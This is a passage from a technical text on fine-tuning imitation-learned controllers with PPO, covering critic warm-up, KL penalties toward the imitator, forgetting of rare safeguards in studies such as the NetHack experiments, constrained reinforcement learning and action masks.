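For continuous actions, cloning with a squared-error loss teaches the network only the average action, so the engineer must choose how much random noise PPO adds around it. Too much noise makes a good imitator control badly before PPO has changed any weights. If a valve's setting runs from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, about a third of the proposed settings will differ from the cloned one by more than half the valve's range. Kernbach and colleagues set their noise parameter to $e^{-2}$, or about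 0.14.

Too little noise slows learning, partly because the probability ratio becomes extremely sensitive to changes in the average action. Moving the average by a fifth of the noise's standard deviation can change the ratio by about 20%, the usual clip limit. With a standard deviation of 0.01, a change of only 0.002 in the valve's setting is enough to do this.

The critic must also be trained on runs with the same action noise that PPO will use. If those runs always use the imitator's preferred action, the critic predicts higher returns than the noisier controller can achieve, so PPO starts by lowering the probability of most of the actions it samples.

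PPO's optional entropy bonus rewards randomness, which helps a new network explore, but an imitator already chooses good actions in most states. The bonus does the most harm where two actions have similar returns. If the returns differ by 0.02 and the bonus has a weight of 0.01, the best policy under the combined objective takes the worse action about 12% of the time. An engineer who fine-tunes a good imitator can usually start with the bonus at zero and add it only if exploration stops too early.

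Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, did set it to zero when they trained a network to route connections on printed circuit boards. Their demonstrations came from a search program, which is close to a rule-based expert. The imitator routed 43.1% of real test boards completely and without errors, and PPO raised this to 67.2%. PPO starting from random weights reached 38.0%.

### Clip range and frozen layers

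A narrower clip range limits the damage from one bad batch. In the emergency example, the incentive to reduce the right action's probability stops at about 0.89 with a range of 0.1, compared with 0.79 with a range of 0.2. Song and colleagues used 0.1 for their circuit boards, while Ramrakhya and colleagues used 0.2. A narrower range slows improvement, though, and the damage from a series of bad batches can still add up. *KLip-PPO* shows that clipping only removes the incentive to lower a probability further, whereas a KL penalty toward the previous policy also pushes the probability back up, more strongly the further it has fallen.

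Freezing some of the imitator's layers preserves the features they have learned to detect. Ramrakhya and colleagues froze the image-processing layers throughout PPO because this made training more stable. Kernbach and colleagues froze the main body of the policy network and trained only its final part, which also received the original inputs directly. This design reduced total training steps by 22.1%.

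The direct inputs matter if the frozen layers have discarded information. If the tank's imitator was trained on hardly any low-pressure states, its frozen layers may barely respond to the pressure reading, and PPO could not correct this unless the reading reached the trainable layers another way. Freezing doesn't keep the final decision from changing either, since the trainable layers can still turn the same features into different actions.

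If the policy and critic share layers, training the critic changes those layers and can alter the policy's actions, even when the policy's own output layer is frozen. Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore froze the shared layers during the warm-up. Song and colleagues prevented the critic's training from ever changing them, but this seems to have made little difference. The share of correctly routed boards was 67.2% with this block and 66.5% without it, a gap well within the variation between training runs. All versions in this comparison apparently kept the critic warm-up, so it does not show how much the warm-up contributed.

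### A penalty for leaving the imitator

A more direct restraint is to subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the frozen imitator:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{im}})\big]$$

Here $J_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's ordinary objective, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{im}}$ is the imitator, and the average is over the states the controller visits. Unlike the clip, this penalty always measures how far the policy is from the imitator.

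The weight $\beta$ sets how much extra return a change must bring to be worthwhile. For a single decision, leaving aside the clip, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{im}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$. Suppose the tank's imitator closes the valve with probability 0.01 on a cool day, when closing it would safely save 0.2. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probability rises only to 0.027. With $\beta = 0.05$ it rises to 0.36, and with $\beta = 0.02$ to more than 0.99. But the formula gives the same answers if the critic has merely overestimated the value of closing by 0.2. A strong penalty therefore blocks mistakes and real improvements alike. The right value also depends on the scale of the rewards, so engineers can't simply copy $\beta$ from another task.

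Song and colleagues' results show this trade-off. Fine-tuning with the penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ produced correct routing on 67.2% of boards, compared with 64.0% without the penalty, a difference that could be due to chance. The penalty also preserved more of the imitator's overuse of vias, the connections between a board's layers, which are best kept few. The imitator used 11.9 vias per board, and fine-tuning reduced this to 10.4 with the penalty and 7.7 without it.

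One compromise is to fade out the penalty. Ramrakhya and colleagues tested an earlier method that starts with a penalty weight of 0.2 and multiplies it by 0.995 after each update, without training the critic first. It reached a success rate of 59.7%, compared with 61.9% for their own schedule and 53.6% for the abrupt handover. With their batch size, the weight would fall below 1% of its starting value after roughly 7.5 million of the 300 million steps. A brief penalty at the start therefore gave most of the benefit, although it did not correct the critic's early errors.

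Some researchers leave the penalty out. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a study of robot navigation, found that removing it improved performance, probably because the robot could adapt to obstacle layouts that were rare in the demonstrations. The researchers relied on clipping and frozen layers instead.

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence determines which changes it penalizes most. Suppose the imitator chooses equally between two actions, and PPO reduces the probability of one to 0.001. The penalty in the formula above is about 0.69, but with the policies in the opposite order it is 2.76. The reversed form therefore penalizes PPO for dropping actions that the imitator used, while the form above mainly penalizes new actions.

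Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) chose the reversed form for this reason in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They cloned human driving in Boston and used PPO to adapt the policy to a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The share of trips that reached their goal rose from 42% to over 90%, and the policy also drove more like people in Singapore. A penalty can therefore allow large changes when the reward clearly favours them. Frequent evidence helped here, since driving on the wrong side soon leads to collisions.

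### Signs of a bad handover

Problems usually appear in the training curves within the first updates. Engineers should plot the following quantities from when the policy starts to change, with separate curves for rare conditions where possible.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance is zero or negative | The critic has had too little training, or its training runs used different noise or time limits | Extend the frozen phase and match the settings |
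| Return or success drops sharply, then recovers | The policy is learning from the critic's errors, or its learning rate rises too fast | Restart from the imitator with a longer warm-up and a slower rise |
| The KL divergence from the imitator grows but the return does not | Most changes to the policy are noise | Use larger batches, a lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty |
| The expert's action has a strongly negative average advantage in one condition | The critic predicts too high a return in that condition | Add frozen runs that start there |
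| The policy quickly becomes more random | The critic predicts too much, or the entropy bonus is too large | Retrain the critic or reduce the bonus |
| The policy quickly becomes almost deterministic | The critic predicts too little, so PPO reinforces whatever the controller does | Retrain the critic before continuing |
| Many samples reach the clip limit in the first updates | The learning rate is too high or the exploration noise too small | Lower the rate or increase the noise slightly |

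If a run's score drops and then recovers, it is better to stop the run and start again from the saved imitator, even though the final score may still exceed the imitator's. In Ramrakhya and colleagues' test, the run that dropped and recovered finished 8.3 points below the one with a gradual handover. Good performance in common states can also restore the average return while the response to an emergency remains damaged. Repeating the frozen phase adds little training, since it took less than 3% of all training steps in their test.

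## How fine-tuning loses the expert's safeguards

Training the critic first preserves the imitator's behavior in states that PPO visits. It does little for safeguards that apply in states PPO almost never visits, and some safeguards are lost for reasons unrelated to the handover. An engineer who finds that a controller fails in a rare condition needs to know the cause, because each one has a different remedy.

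### Four causes and their signs

The table assumes that the expert handles the condition safely and the fine-tuned controller does not.

| What happened | Sign | Test that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The imitator never learned the safeguard | Its action already differs from the expert's before PPO starts | More recordings of the condition, or a missing input, correct the imitator |
| Training on other states overwrote it | The imitator passes and later versions fail, although the reward favours the safeguard | Forcing the expert's action in the condition raises the return |
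| The reward pays for dropping it | The imitator passes and later versions fail, but the failing versions earn more | Forcing the expert's action in the condition lowers the return |
| Nobody carried the code over | The network agrees with the recorded actions, but the complete system still fails | Attaching the expert's code to the imitator removes the failure |

These tests start from saved simulator states in which the rare condition has just begun. From each state, the engineer runs the expert, the imitator and several versions of the controller saved during PPO. To force the expert's action, the engineer repeats the fine-tuned controller's runs and substitutes that action wherever the safeguard applies. The engineer must score both sets of runs with the training reward and discount factor, because PPO optimises the discounted sum of that reward. Causes can also combine, as when training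 overwrites a safeguard that the reward does not favour, in which case later training will not restore it.

Missing code is easy to overlook because it may leave no trace in the recordings. Suppose the tank's expert includes a routine that opens the valve when the temperature reading has not changed for ten minutes, which suggests a stuck sensor. If the engineer records only the threshold rule's decisions, the routine's actions never enter the data. The imitator can then match every recorded action and still let the tank overheat when the sensor sticks. In the grid controller described earlier, ordinary code reconnects lines and the network has no output for that action, so installing the network alone would lose that safeguard. A line-by-line inventory of the expert's program can find such gaps before training starts.

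### Why rare visits don't protect a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard applies in one step out of 100,000. In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues used batches of 2,048 steps. The chance that such a batch contains the condition at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{2048} \approx 0.020$$

About 98% of batches therefore contain no example of the safeguard, yet every batch changes the weights that produce it. With the same settings, PPO goes through each batch ten times in groups of 64 steps, making 320 weight updates per batch. On average, the network is updated about 15,600 times between occurrences of the condition.

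Real conditions also tend to come in clusters. If each period of low pressure lasts 50 steps, the same overall frequency means an average of one period every five million steps. A training run of a million steps has about an 82% chance of containing none.

Even visiting a state where the safeguard applies may not help preserve it. If the network still takes the protective action and the critic predicts the result correctly, the advantage is close to zero, so PPO barely reinforces the action. Correction starts only after the network chooses the wrong action during such a visit.

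Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, use the term churn for changes in a network's output on states outside the training batch. Let $f(s)$ be the score the network gives an action in state $s$. If an update on state $s$ pushes that score up or down by a signal $\delta$ with learning rate $\alpha$, the score in another state $s'$ changes by approximately

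$$\Delta f(s') \approx \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta f(s')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(s)$$

The last part measures how much the two states rely on the same weights. If they share no weights, it is zero and $s'$ is unaffected. Otherwise, training on one state also changes what the controller does in the other.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states. That rate probably doesn't apply to a confident imitator trained with PPO, because DQN's preferred action can flip whenever two actions have nearly equal values. But churn also affects PPO, and Tang and Berseth link it to policy changes beyond the limits PPO is meant to impose.

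A toy problem in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) shows when spillover does the most damage. An agent must walk right to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its only input is a number $o$, which is $-c$ on the way out and $+c$ on the way back. The probability of stepping right depends on the score $wo + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are the agent's only weights. The researchers trained the agent first on the way back, then on the whole trip.

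For this model, the formula above can be worked out exactly. An update that raises the score for stepping right by 1 on the way out also raises it on the way back by

$$\frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}$$

Nothing the agent learns on the outward trip carries over to the return trip when $c = 1$, but when $c = 0.1$, 98% of each thing it learns does, even though stepping right is wrong on the way back. Consistent with this, smaller values of $c$ caused more forgetting in the experiments. A longer outward trip also made forgetting worse, because the agent took longer to reach the states where it could relearn the way back.

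The tank controller has the same weakness if low pressure changes the network's input only slightly. PPO may learn to keep the valve closed a minute longer on a cool day, and most of that change will carry over to low-pressure states. Rescaling the pressure reading so that low pressure changes the input more is a simple precaution.

Small updates have the largest total effect when they all push in the same direction. Suppose the imitator gives the protective action a probability of 0.99, which means its score is 4.6 higher than the other action's. If each of 15,600 updates moves this gap by 0.01 in a random direction, the total change has a standard deviation of about 1.25, and the probability will usually stay above 0.88. If each update instead lowers the gap by 0.0005, the gap falls by 7.8 in total and the probability drops to 0.04.

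### The NetHack experiment

Wołczyk and colleagues also tested fine-tuning on a network cloned from AutoAscend, a large bot with hand-written rules that had won a NetHack contest for AI systems. NetHack is a computer game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and searches for food. Another team had already trained the network, which has 33 million parameters, to copy AutoAscend using 115 billion recorded steps. The cloned network scored 5,218 points on average.

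The researchers fine-tuned the imitator with a version of PPO that runs many games in parallel, using increases in the game score as the reward. They tried plain PPO and three versions with an added penalty to preserve what the imitator had learned. Each fine-tuned score is an average over 1,000 games per training run.

| Training | Score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator, no fine-tuning | 5,218 | – |
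| PPO from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Imitator, then plain PPO | 647 | 1.02 |
| Imitator, then PPO with a penalty on weight changes | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Imitator, then PPO with rehearsal of recorded states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Imitator, then PPO with a tie to the imitator in visited states | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain PPO destroyed 88% of the imitator's score and ended below PPO from random weights. The best penalty doubled the imitator's score instead.

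The researchers trained the critic for 500 million steps before fine-tuning, with the rest of the network frozen, so an untrained critic does not explain the loss. The entropy bonus may have contributed, since they turned it off in the runs with penalties but apparently left a small one in the plain run. However, the version with a penalty on weight changes also fell below the imitator's score without an entropy bonus, which suggests that the bonus was not the main problem. The policy and critic also shared layers, so later critic updates could still have altered the policy.

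To see which skills the training had damaged, the researchers let AutoAscend play until it first reached a particular level, saved the game, and had each network continue from there. They prepared 200 saved games for each of two levels and repeated the test every 25 million training steps. An ordinary game score depends on both whether the controller can reach a situation and whether it can handle it, and this test separates the two.

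On level 4, plain PPO lost much of the imitator's ability. Rehearsal and keeping the policy close to the imitator improved performance throughout, but penalizing weight changes helped only for a while.

The other level was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boulders into pits. Solving it brings no immediate reward but gives access to equipment that is valuable later. With plain PPO, the controller lost this skill as it learned strategies that brought rewards sooner. One possible reason is that it seldom survived long enough to benefit from the equipment. Discounting is a less likely reason, since the discount factor of 0.999999 preserves 97% of a reward's value after 30,000 steps.

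The tie to the imitator produced the highest overall score but also struggled to preserve the Sokoban skill. An engineer who looked only at the final score would have chosen the tie and missed this loss. Early in training, the controller never reached Sokoban, so the tie did not apply there. Rehearsal preserved the skill better because AutoAscend's recorded games included the puzzle.

### Two kinds of gap

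Wołczyk and colleagues divide a task's states into close states, which the controller visits from the start of training, and far states, which it reaches only once it handles the close ones well. They describe two situations in which training on the close states ruins the controller's behaviour in the far ones.

An imperfect cloning gap arises when the imitator is a slightly flawed copy of a good expert. Cloning a rule-based expert usually leaves this gap. The imitator's small errors compound, so it rarely gets as far as the expert did. In NetHack, for example, the imitator seldom left the first level, so PPO then trained mostly on first-level states and overwrote what the network had learned about deeper levels.

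A state coverage gap arises when the network has learned the far states well but has never been trained on the close ones. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a peg and push another object around a wall. Before fine-tuning, the network had mastered the last two stages but not the first two. While it learned to hammer and push, it forgot the later stages, and plain fine-tuning did no better than training from random weights. With rehearsal, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. The problem is not specific to PPO, since this test used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data.

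The researchers found the same pattern with PPO in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the network had been trained only from the seventh room onwards before fine-tuning. Its success rate in that room fell while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the network began reaching the room again, but never returned to its original level.

A coverage gap can also occur with a rule-based expert. De Jong and colleagues removed idle steps from their grid recordings and used ordinary code to decide when to run the network. If such a network then ran at every step during PPO fine-tuning, it would receive thousands of unfamiliar quiet states for each overload it had learned to handle.

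A rare condition resembles a far state, but the controller has less chance of relearning how to handle it. As a NetHack player improves, it reaches deeper levels more often, and training there can restore some lost skills. Pump failures do not become more common as control of the tank improves, so the controller gets no extra practice at handling them.

The robot tests also show that partial forgetting can cause complete failure. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, the network still gave high probability to many correct actions in the final stage, but its success rate there had fallen to zero. A larger network did not prevent forgetting in these tests.

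### Which retention method suits which gap

The two most successful methods add the same kind of KL penalty to PPO's loss, but average it over different states. Kickstarting, the tie to the imitator in the NetHack results, uses the reversed form of the penalty for leaving the imitator described earlier:

$$L_{\text{kick}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{im}}, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

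where the average covers the states that the current controller visits. Rehearsal uses a stored set of states $\mathcal{B}$ instead:

$$L_{\text{rehearse}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{B}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{im}}, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

In NetHack, the stored set came from about 8,000 of AutoAscend's games. Rehearsal's weight stayed constant, while kickstarting's halved about every 35,000 training steps.

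The penalty on weight changes is called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds

$$L_{\text{EWC}} = \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{im}})^2$$

where $\theta_i^{\text{im}}$ is the imitator's value for weight $i$ and $F_i$ estimates how strongly that weight affects its outputs. The researchers also tested episodic memory, which keeps old experience among the data used for training.

| Method | What it needs | Where it works |
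|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting | A frozen copy of the imitator | Imperfect cloning gap, for states the controller still visits |
| Rehearsal | Stored states from the expert or the imitator's training | State coverage gap, and skills the controller has stopped using |
| EWC | The imitator's weights and their importance | Either gap, but less effectively; useful when no recordings are available |
| Episodic memory | An algorithm that reuses old data, which excludes standard PPO | State coverage gap |

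Kickstarting failed completely in the tests with a coverage gap, because it also trained the network to copy the imitator in the close states, where the imitator's behaviour was useless. Rehearsal lets the network change its behaviour in any state outside the stored set. Wołczyk and colleagues recommend trying both methods when in doubt, but warn that any retention method can preserve an imitator's mistakes.

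If a safeguard is needed once in 100,000 steps, the states that call for it make up only 0.001% of those in the kickstarting penalty. If an engineer fills a tenth of the rehearsal set with such states, their share is 10,000 times larger. Rehearsal protects the safeguard only if the target action is right. Where the imitator never learned the safeguard, rehearsing its own output would preserve the error, so the stored label must come from the expert.

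Reducing churn in general may not be enough to preserve a safeguard. Tang and Berseth's method, CHAIN, penalises changes in the network's output on a second batch of data while it trains on the first. In their tests, this reduced churn and improved learning. But if both batches come from ordinary operation, the second will rarely include the condition that triggers the safeguard either.

### When the reward pays for dropping a precaution

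None of these methods changes what the reward favours. Suppose a controller that takes a precaution earns $r$ per step and never fails. Without the precaution it earns an extra $g$ per step, but each step brings a probability $h$ of a failure that costs a penalty $P$ and ends the episode. The expected return with the precaution is $r/(1-\gamma)$. Without it, the expected return $V$ satisfies

$$V = r + g - hP + (1-h)\gamma V$$

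Solving for $V$ and comparing the two returns shows that dropping the precaution pays when

$$g > h\left(P + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the total loss from a failure: the penalty plus the future reward lost when the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the lost future reward equals 99 steps of reward, or 100 if the failing step also earns nothing. If ending the episode is the only penalty, a 0.1% gain in reward therefore outweighs a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per step.

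For a grid controller that acts every five minutes, 100,000 steps take about 347 days. Under the reward PPO is maximizing, a 0.1% improvement in routine operation therefore justifies roughly one more blackout a year. By the same formula, if the precaution lowers the reward by 1%, the penalty $P$ must exceed about 900 steps of reward for the precaution to be worth keeping. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 instead increases the future reward lost in a blackout to 999 steps' worth, which is almost enough without any penalty.

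Delay between the mistake and the failure raises the required penalty further. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) analyses systems in which an unsafe action makes failure certain within $H$ steps, after which the controller pays a cost $C$ at every step forever. If rewards before failure lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, safe actions are sure to be optimal when

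$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

In the tank, rewards range from 0.8 to 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If failure follows within an hour, the lost reward alone is enough to deter it. If failure follows after 300 minutes, $C$ must be about 3.1, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 310 at the moment of failure. If the delay is an eight-hour shift, the single penalty must be about 2,400.

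*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that, in systems without randomness, any large enough finite penalty makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever that is possible. It also notes that a very large penalty can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems in practice. The guarantee applies only to the optimal controller, which PPO may not find if training contains no failures to learn from. When every available action carries some risk, the penalty only sets how much reward the controller should give up to reduce that risk.

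### When fine-tuning makes a controller safer

Fine-tuning can also remove unsafe behaviour that the imitator already had. In *PAC-ACT*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to press a probe against four regions of a rubber-and-metal part. The imitator learned from 800 successful demonstrations. It received camera images and joint angles but no force readings, and it sometimes pressed far too hard. During PPO, the simulator measured the force, and the reward penalised readings outside the safe range, which had an upper limit of 60 newtons. The reward also penalised departures from the imitator's actions.

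| Measure on the contour-following task | Imitator | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reached all four regions | 60% | 100% |
| Force readings above 60 newtons | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| Highest force in any episode | 8,452.5 newtons | 120.9 newtons |
| Average force | 38.67 newtons | 3.92 newtons |

These are large improvements, although the evaluation covered only 50 simulated episodes per controller, and the fine-tuned controller still exceeded the limit in three of them (6%). The size of the improvement per episode is unclear because the imitator's figures conflict. The paper reports that 20% of the imitator's episodes exceeded 60 newtons but also gives a median peak force of 105.4, which would put at least half of them above the limit.

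PPO could correct this problem because excessive force was common and the reward penalised it. At the imitator's rate, 2,048 readings would include about 94 above the limit, whereas a condition that occurs once in 100,000 steps would appear 0.02 times on average in the same number of steps. The network learned gentler movements even though it had no force input, so fine-tuning can sometimes compensate for a missing measurement if the other inputs contain enough information about the danger.

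In a separate test in the same study, Pang and colleagues left part of the desired behaviour out of the reward. They rewarded only success, meaning contact with all four regions. With a KL penalty on changes between successive policies, the arm continued to follow the contour and reached 100% success. Without the penalty, it learned a shortcut that touched several boundaries directly. Its success rate peaked at 88.5% in one stretch of training, so someone looking only at success rates could have missed the change. The researchers did not report contact forces for this test.

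### Evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less

Recent work on language models seems to contradict the NetHack result. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with further supervised training on three language tasks and one robot task. Both methods could learn the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. Forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. This relationship explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

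Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on actions the model already takes, making some more likely and others less likely, so the result tends to stay close to the original model. Supervised training can train the model on answers it would almost never have given. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with language models of up to eight billion parameters, and found that training on the model's own outputs mattered more than an explicit KL penalty.

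Chen and colleagues also found an exception in a simple mathematical model. When the policy was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old behaviour than supervised training did (0.70 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1). When the policy had two peaks, reinforcement learning kept the old peak largely intact, while supervised training lost 0.12. Many controllers with continuous actions output a single bell curve in each state, so they may resemble the first case, although the comparison is loose because the mathematical model has no states.

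Later studies generally support the advantage but disagree about its cause. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning preserves every valid strategy the original model used, while supervised training preserves only those in the demonstrations. It also reports that a supervised model beat the reinforcement-learning models on a difficult science test. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning retained more ability despite a larger KL divergence, which does not fit the explanation from Shenfeld and colleagues. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models drifted almost equally far from the original, but one retained 95% of its earlier ability and the other 83%.

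Experiments with robot models show that the training method is only part of the explanation. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned large pretrained robot models on one task after another using GRPO, a relative of PPO. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. In their main tests, success on earlier tasks fell by less than two percentage points. They then changed one part of the method at a time.

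| Version | Success on trained tasks at the end | Change from the start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, reinforcement learning, LoRA | 81.2% | +24.3 |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | −27.0 |
| Network of 12 million parameters instead of the large model | 13.1% | −53.7 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3% | −49.6 |

Reinforcement learning did not protect the earlier abilities of the small network, or of the large one when all its weights could change. The researchers measured how strongly updates for the current task interfered with those abilities, and found eight times as much interference in the small network. This matters for industrial controllers, which are often small; the Huawei team's original grid network had about 4.4 million weights. The NetHack network may have forgotten so much partly because it was also far smaller than the robot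 model, with 33 million parameters compared with seven billion.

These studies measure forgetting by testing other tasks, such as answering general-knowledge questions or opening a drawer. Good average scores on such tests show that broad abilities survive, but a response to one rare condition can disappear without affecting those scores. The comparison with supervised training shows that reinforcement learning usually does less damage, but not that it is safe for a particular skill.

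The proposed explanation is weakest for states that training never visits. When training visits a state, PPO can raise the probability only of actions it samples there, and the rewards reflect how those actions turn out. The probabilities in unvisited states also change, because all states share the network's weights, but no reward shows whether those changes are harmful. Measuring the average KL divergence during training does not solve this, because even a reversed response to a rare condition barely changes the average, as in the tank example.

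## Keeping the safeguards, in training and outside the network

PPO can change anything the network has learned but not the code outside it, so the safest place for a safeguard is ordinary code that keeps running in the finished controller. Some safeguards don't fit there because they take too long to compute at every step or depend on a skilled sequence of actions. The table lists a suggested place for each kind.

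| Safeguard | Where to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, such as opening the valve at low pressure | Runtime check that blocks the other action | It needs one line of code and almost no time |
| Simulation of an action's effect | Runtime check on the network's proposal | Simulating one proposal is much cheaper than simulating every option |
| Slow search, such as the N-1 check | The expert, which takes over in risky states | The search runs only when the risk justifies the time |
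| Recovery that takes many steps | Extra training in rare states, with the expert as a fallback | Blocking single actions does not produce a good sequence |
| Preference that allows exceptions, such as limiting wear | A cost in training | Only the average matters |
| Emergency shutdown | A separate, trusted controller | It must work even if the network's output is useless |

### Giving safety its own budget

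Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety separate from the reward. The designer assigns a cost to each unwanted event and sets a budget $d$. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return whose cost stays within the budget:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ is the expected total cost. The usual approach combines them in one objective, the Lagrangian:

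$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per unit of cost. Training raises it when the measured cost $\hat{J}_C$ exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a second critic that predicts future cost, so that every action has a cost advantage as well as a reward advantage. PPO can then use the reward advantage minus $\lambda$ times the cost advantage. If closing the tank's valve at low pressure has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 1, PPO discourages it once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost is within the budget, so the designer doesn't have to guess a large enough penalty.

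The budget limits the average but not the worst case. Suppose a grid controller is allowed an average of one overloaded five-minute step every two days, or 50 in 100 days. If those steps are isolated, they do little harm, because a line disconnects only after three overloaded steps in a row. But all 50 could also fall on one day, which would probably end in a blackout. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that constraints of this kind can still permit rare, catastrophic failures.

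A budget may also be too coarse to enforce a safeguard that is rarely needed. If the tank's budget allows one unsafe valve decision per 1,000 minutes, a controller that ignores low pressure completely still meets it, because low pressure occurs in only one minute out of 10,000. The multiplier then falls to zero. A better budget covers low pressure alone, for example by allowing a wrong decision in at most 1% of low-pressure minutes. But most ordinary batches contain no such minutes, so they can't be used to measure that error rate.

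Some methods give each state its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a single multiplier pools risk over all states and cannot guarantee safety in individual states. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) adds a multiplier network to PPO for autonomous driving. The network's output should be zero in safe states, finite at the edge of safety, and extremely large where no safe option remains. A multiplier network still has to learn about rare states from data, and it can make training less stable.

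Even a single multiplier can swing widely. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so the exact best $\lambda$ is zero when the cost is under budget and the largest permitted value when it is over. While $\lambda$ is near zero, little in PPO's objective preserves the safeguard, so the last version of a controller may not be the safest. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective to avoid $\lambda$'s jump between zero and its maximum. Their method met its budget in all six test settings, but those budgets, too, were limits on average cost. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces the swings by treating the cost as a signal for a feedback controller to regulate.

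### Training where the safeguard acts

Starting episodes in rare conditions helps PPO as well as the recording of the expert. An engineer with a simulator can do it as follows:

1. Run the expert with rare conditions switched on. At each step, calculate its action with and without the safeguard.
2. Whenever the two actions differ, save the complete simulator state, along with the state a few minutes earlier.
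3. Start some of PPO's episodes from the saved states and the rest normally.
4. Keep some saved states out of training and use them for tests.

If a tenth of the tank's training minutes have low pressure, a batch of 2,000 minutes contains 200 examples instead of 0.2. The 1% limit then allows wrong decisions in two of those minutes per batch, so PPO can measure how often the controller is wrong in every batch. The reward signal also improves because overheating occurs in more batches. By the earlier estimate, a controller without the safeguard overheats the tank about once in 1,000 low-pressure minutes. That is about once every five batches with the resets, compared with once every 5,000 without them.

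Resets do not change what the reward favours. The tank's original reward favours dropping the safeguard, so resets would only teach PPO to drop it sooner. The engineer has to raise the penalty or add a cost before using resets. Too many resets can also reduce performance in ordinary operation.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) reported the closest experiment on such training in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. They used DDPG, an algorithm that reuses old data, to train a simulated rover to reach a target among obstacles. A trusted controller then took over whenever the network's next action would have made a safe stop impossible. They updated the network only during these takeovers, about 71,000 times in total, and then tested it without the trusted controller from 1,000 starting points. Runs with a dangerous action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

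Continuing the original training for three million more samples helped less. But the updates also used samples from ordinary driving, so training in dangerous states may not explain the whole gain. Training and testing also used the same obstacles.

If a simulator can't load a saved state, the expert can sometimes bring the system to that state. In one version of jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), the expert controls the first part of each episode, which shrinks as training progresses, and the network controls the rest. This gives the network early practice in states the expert reaches, but not in dangerous states the expert avoids.

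### Masks and shields

An action mask is the simplest runtime check. For each state, it gives every action a value $m(s,a)$ of 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if it is not. The controller then chooses with the probabilities

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} m(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

At low pressure, the tank's mask forbids closing the valve, so the probability of opening it is 1 regardless of the network's output. Changing the weights doesn't affect the action there, so PPO gets no signal from that state. Training on other states can then raise the network's unmasked probability of closing the valve at low pressure, which has no effect while the mask is on. The mask must therefore stay in place after training.

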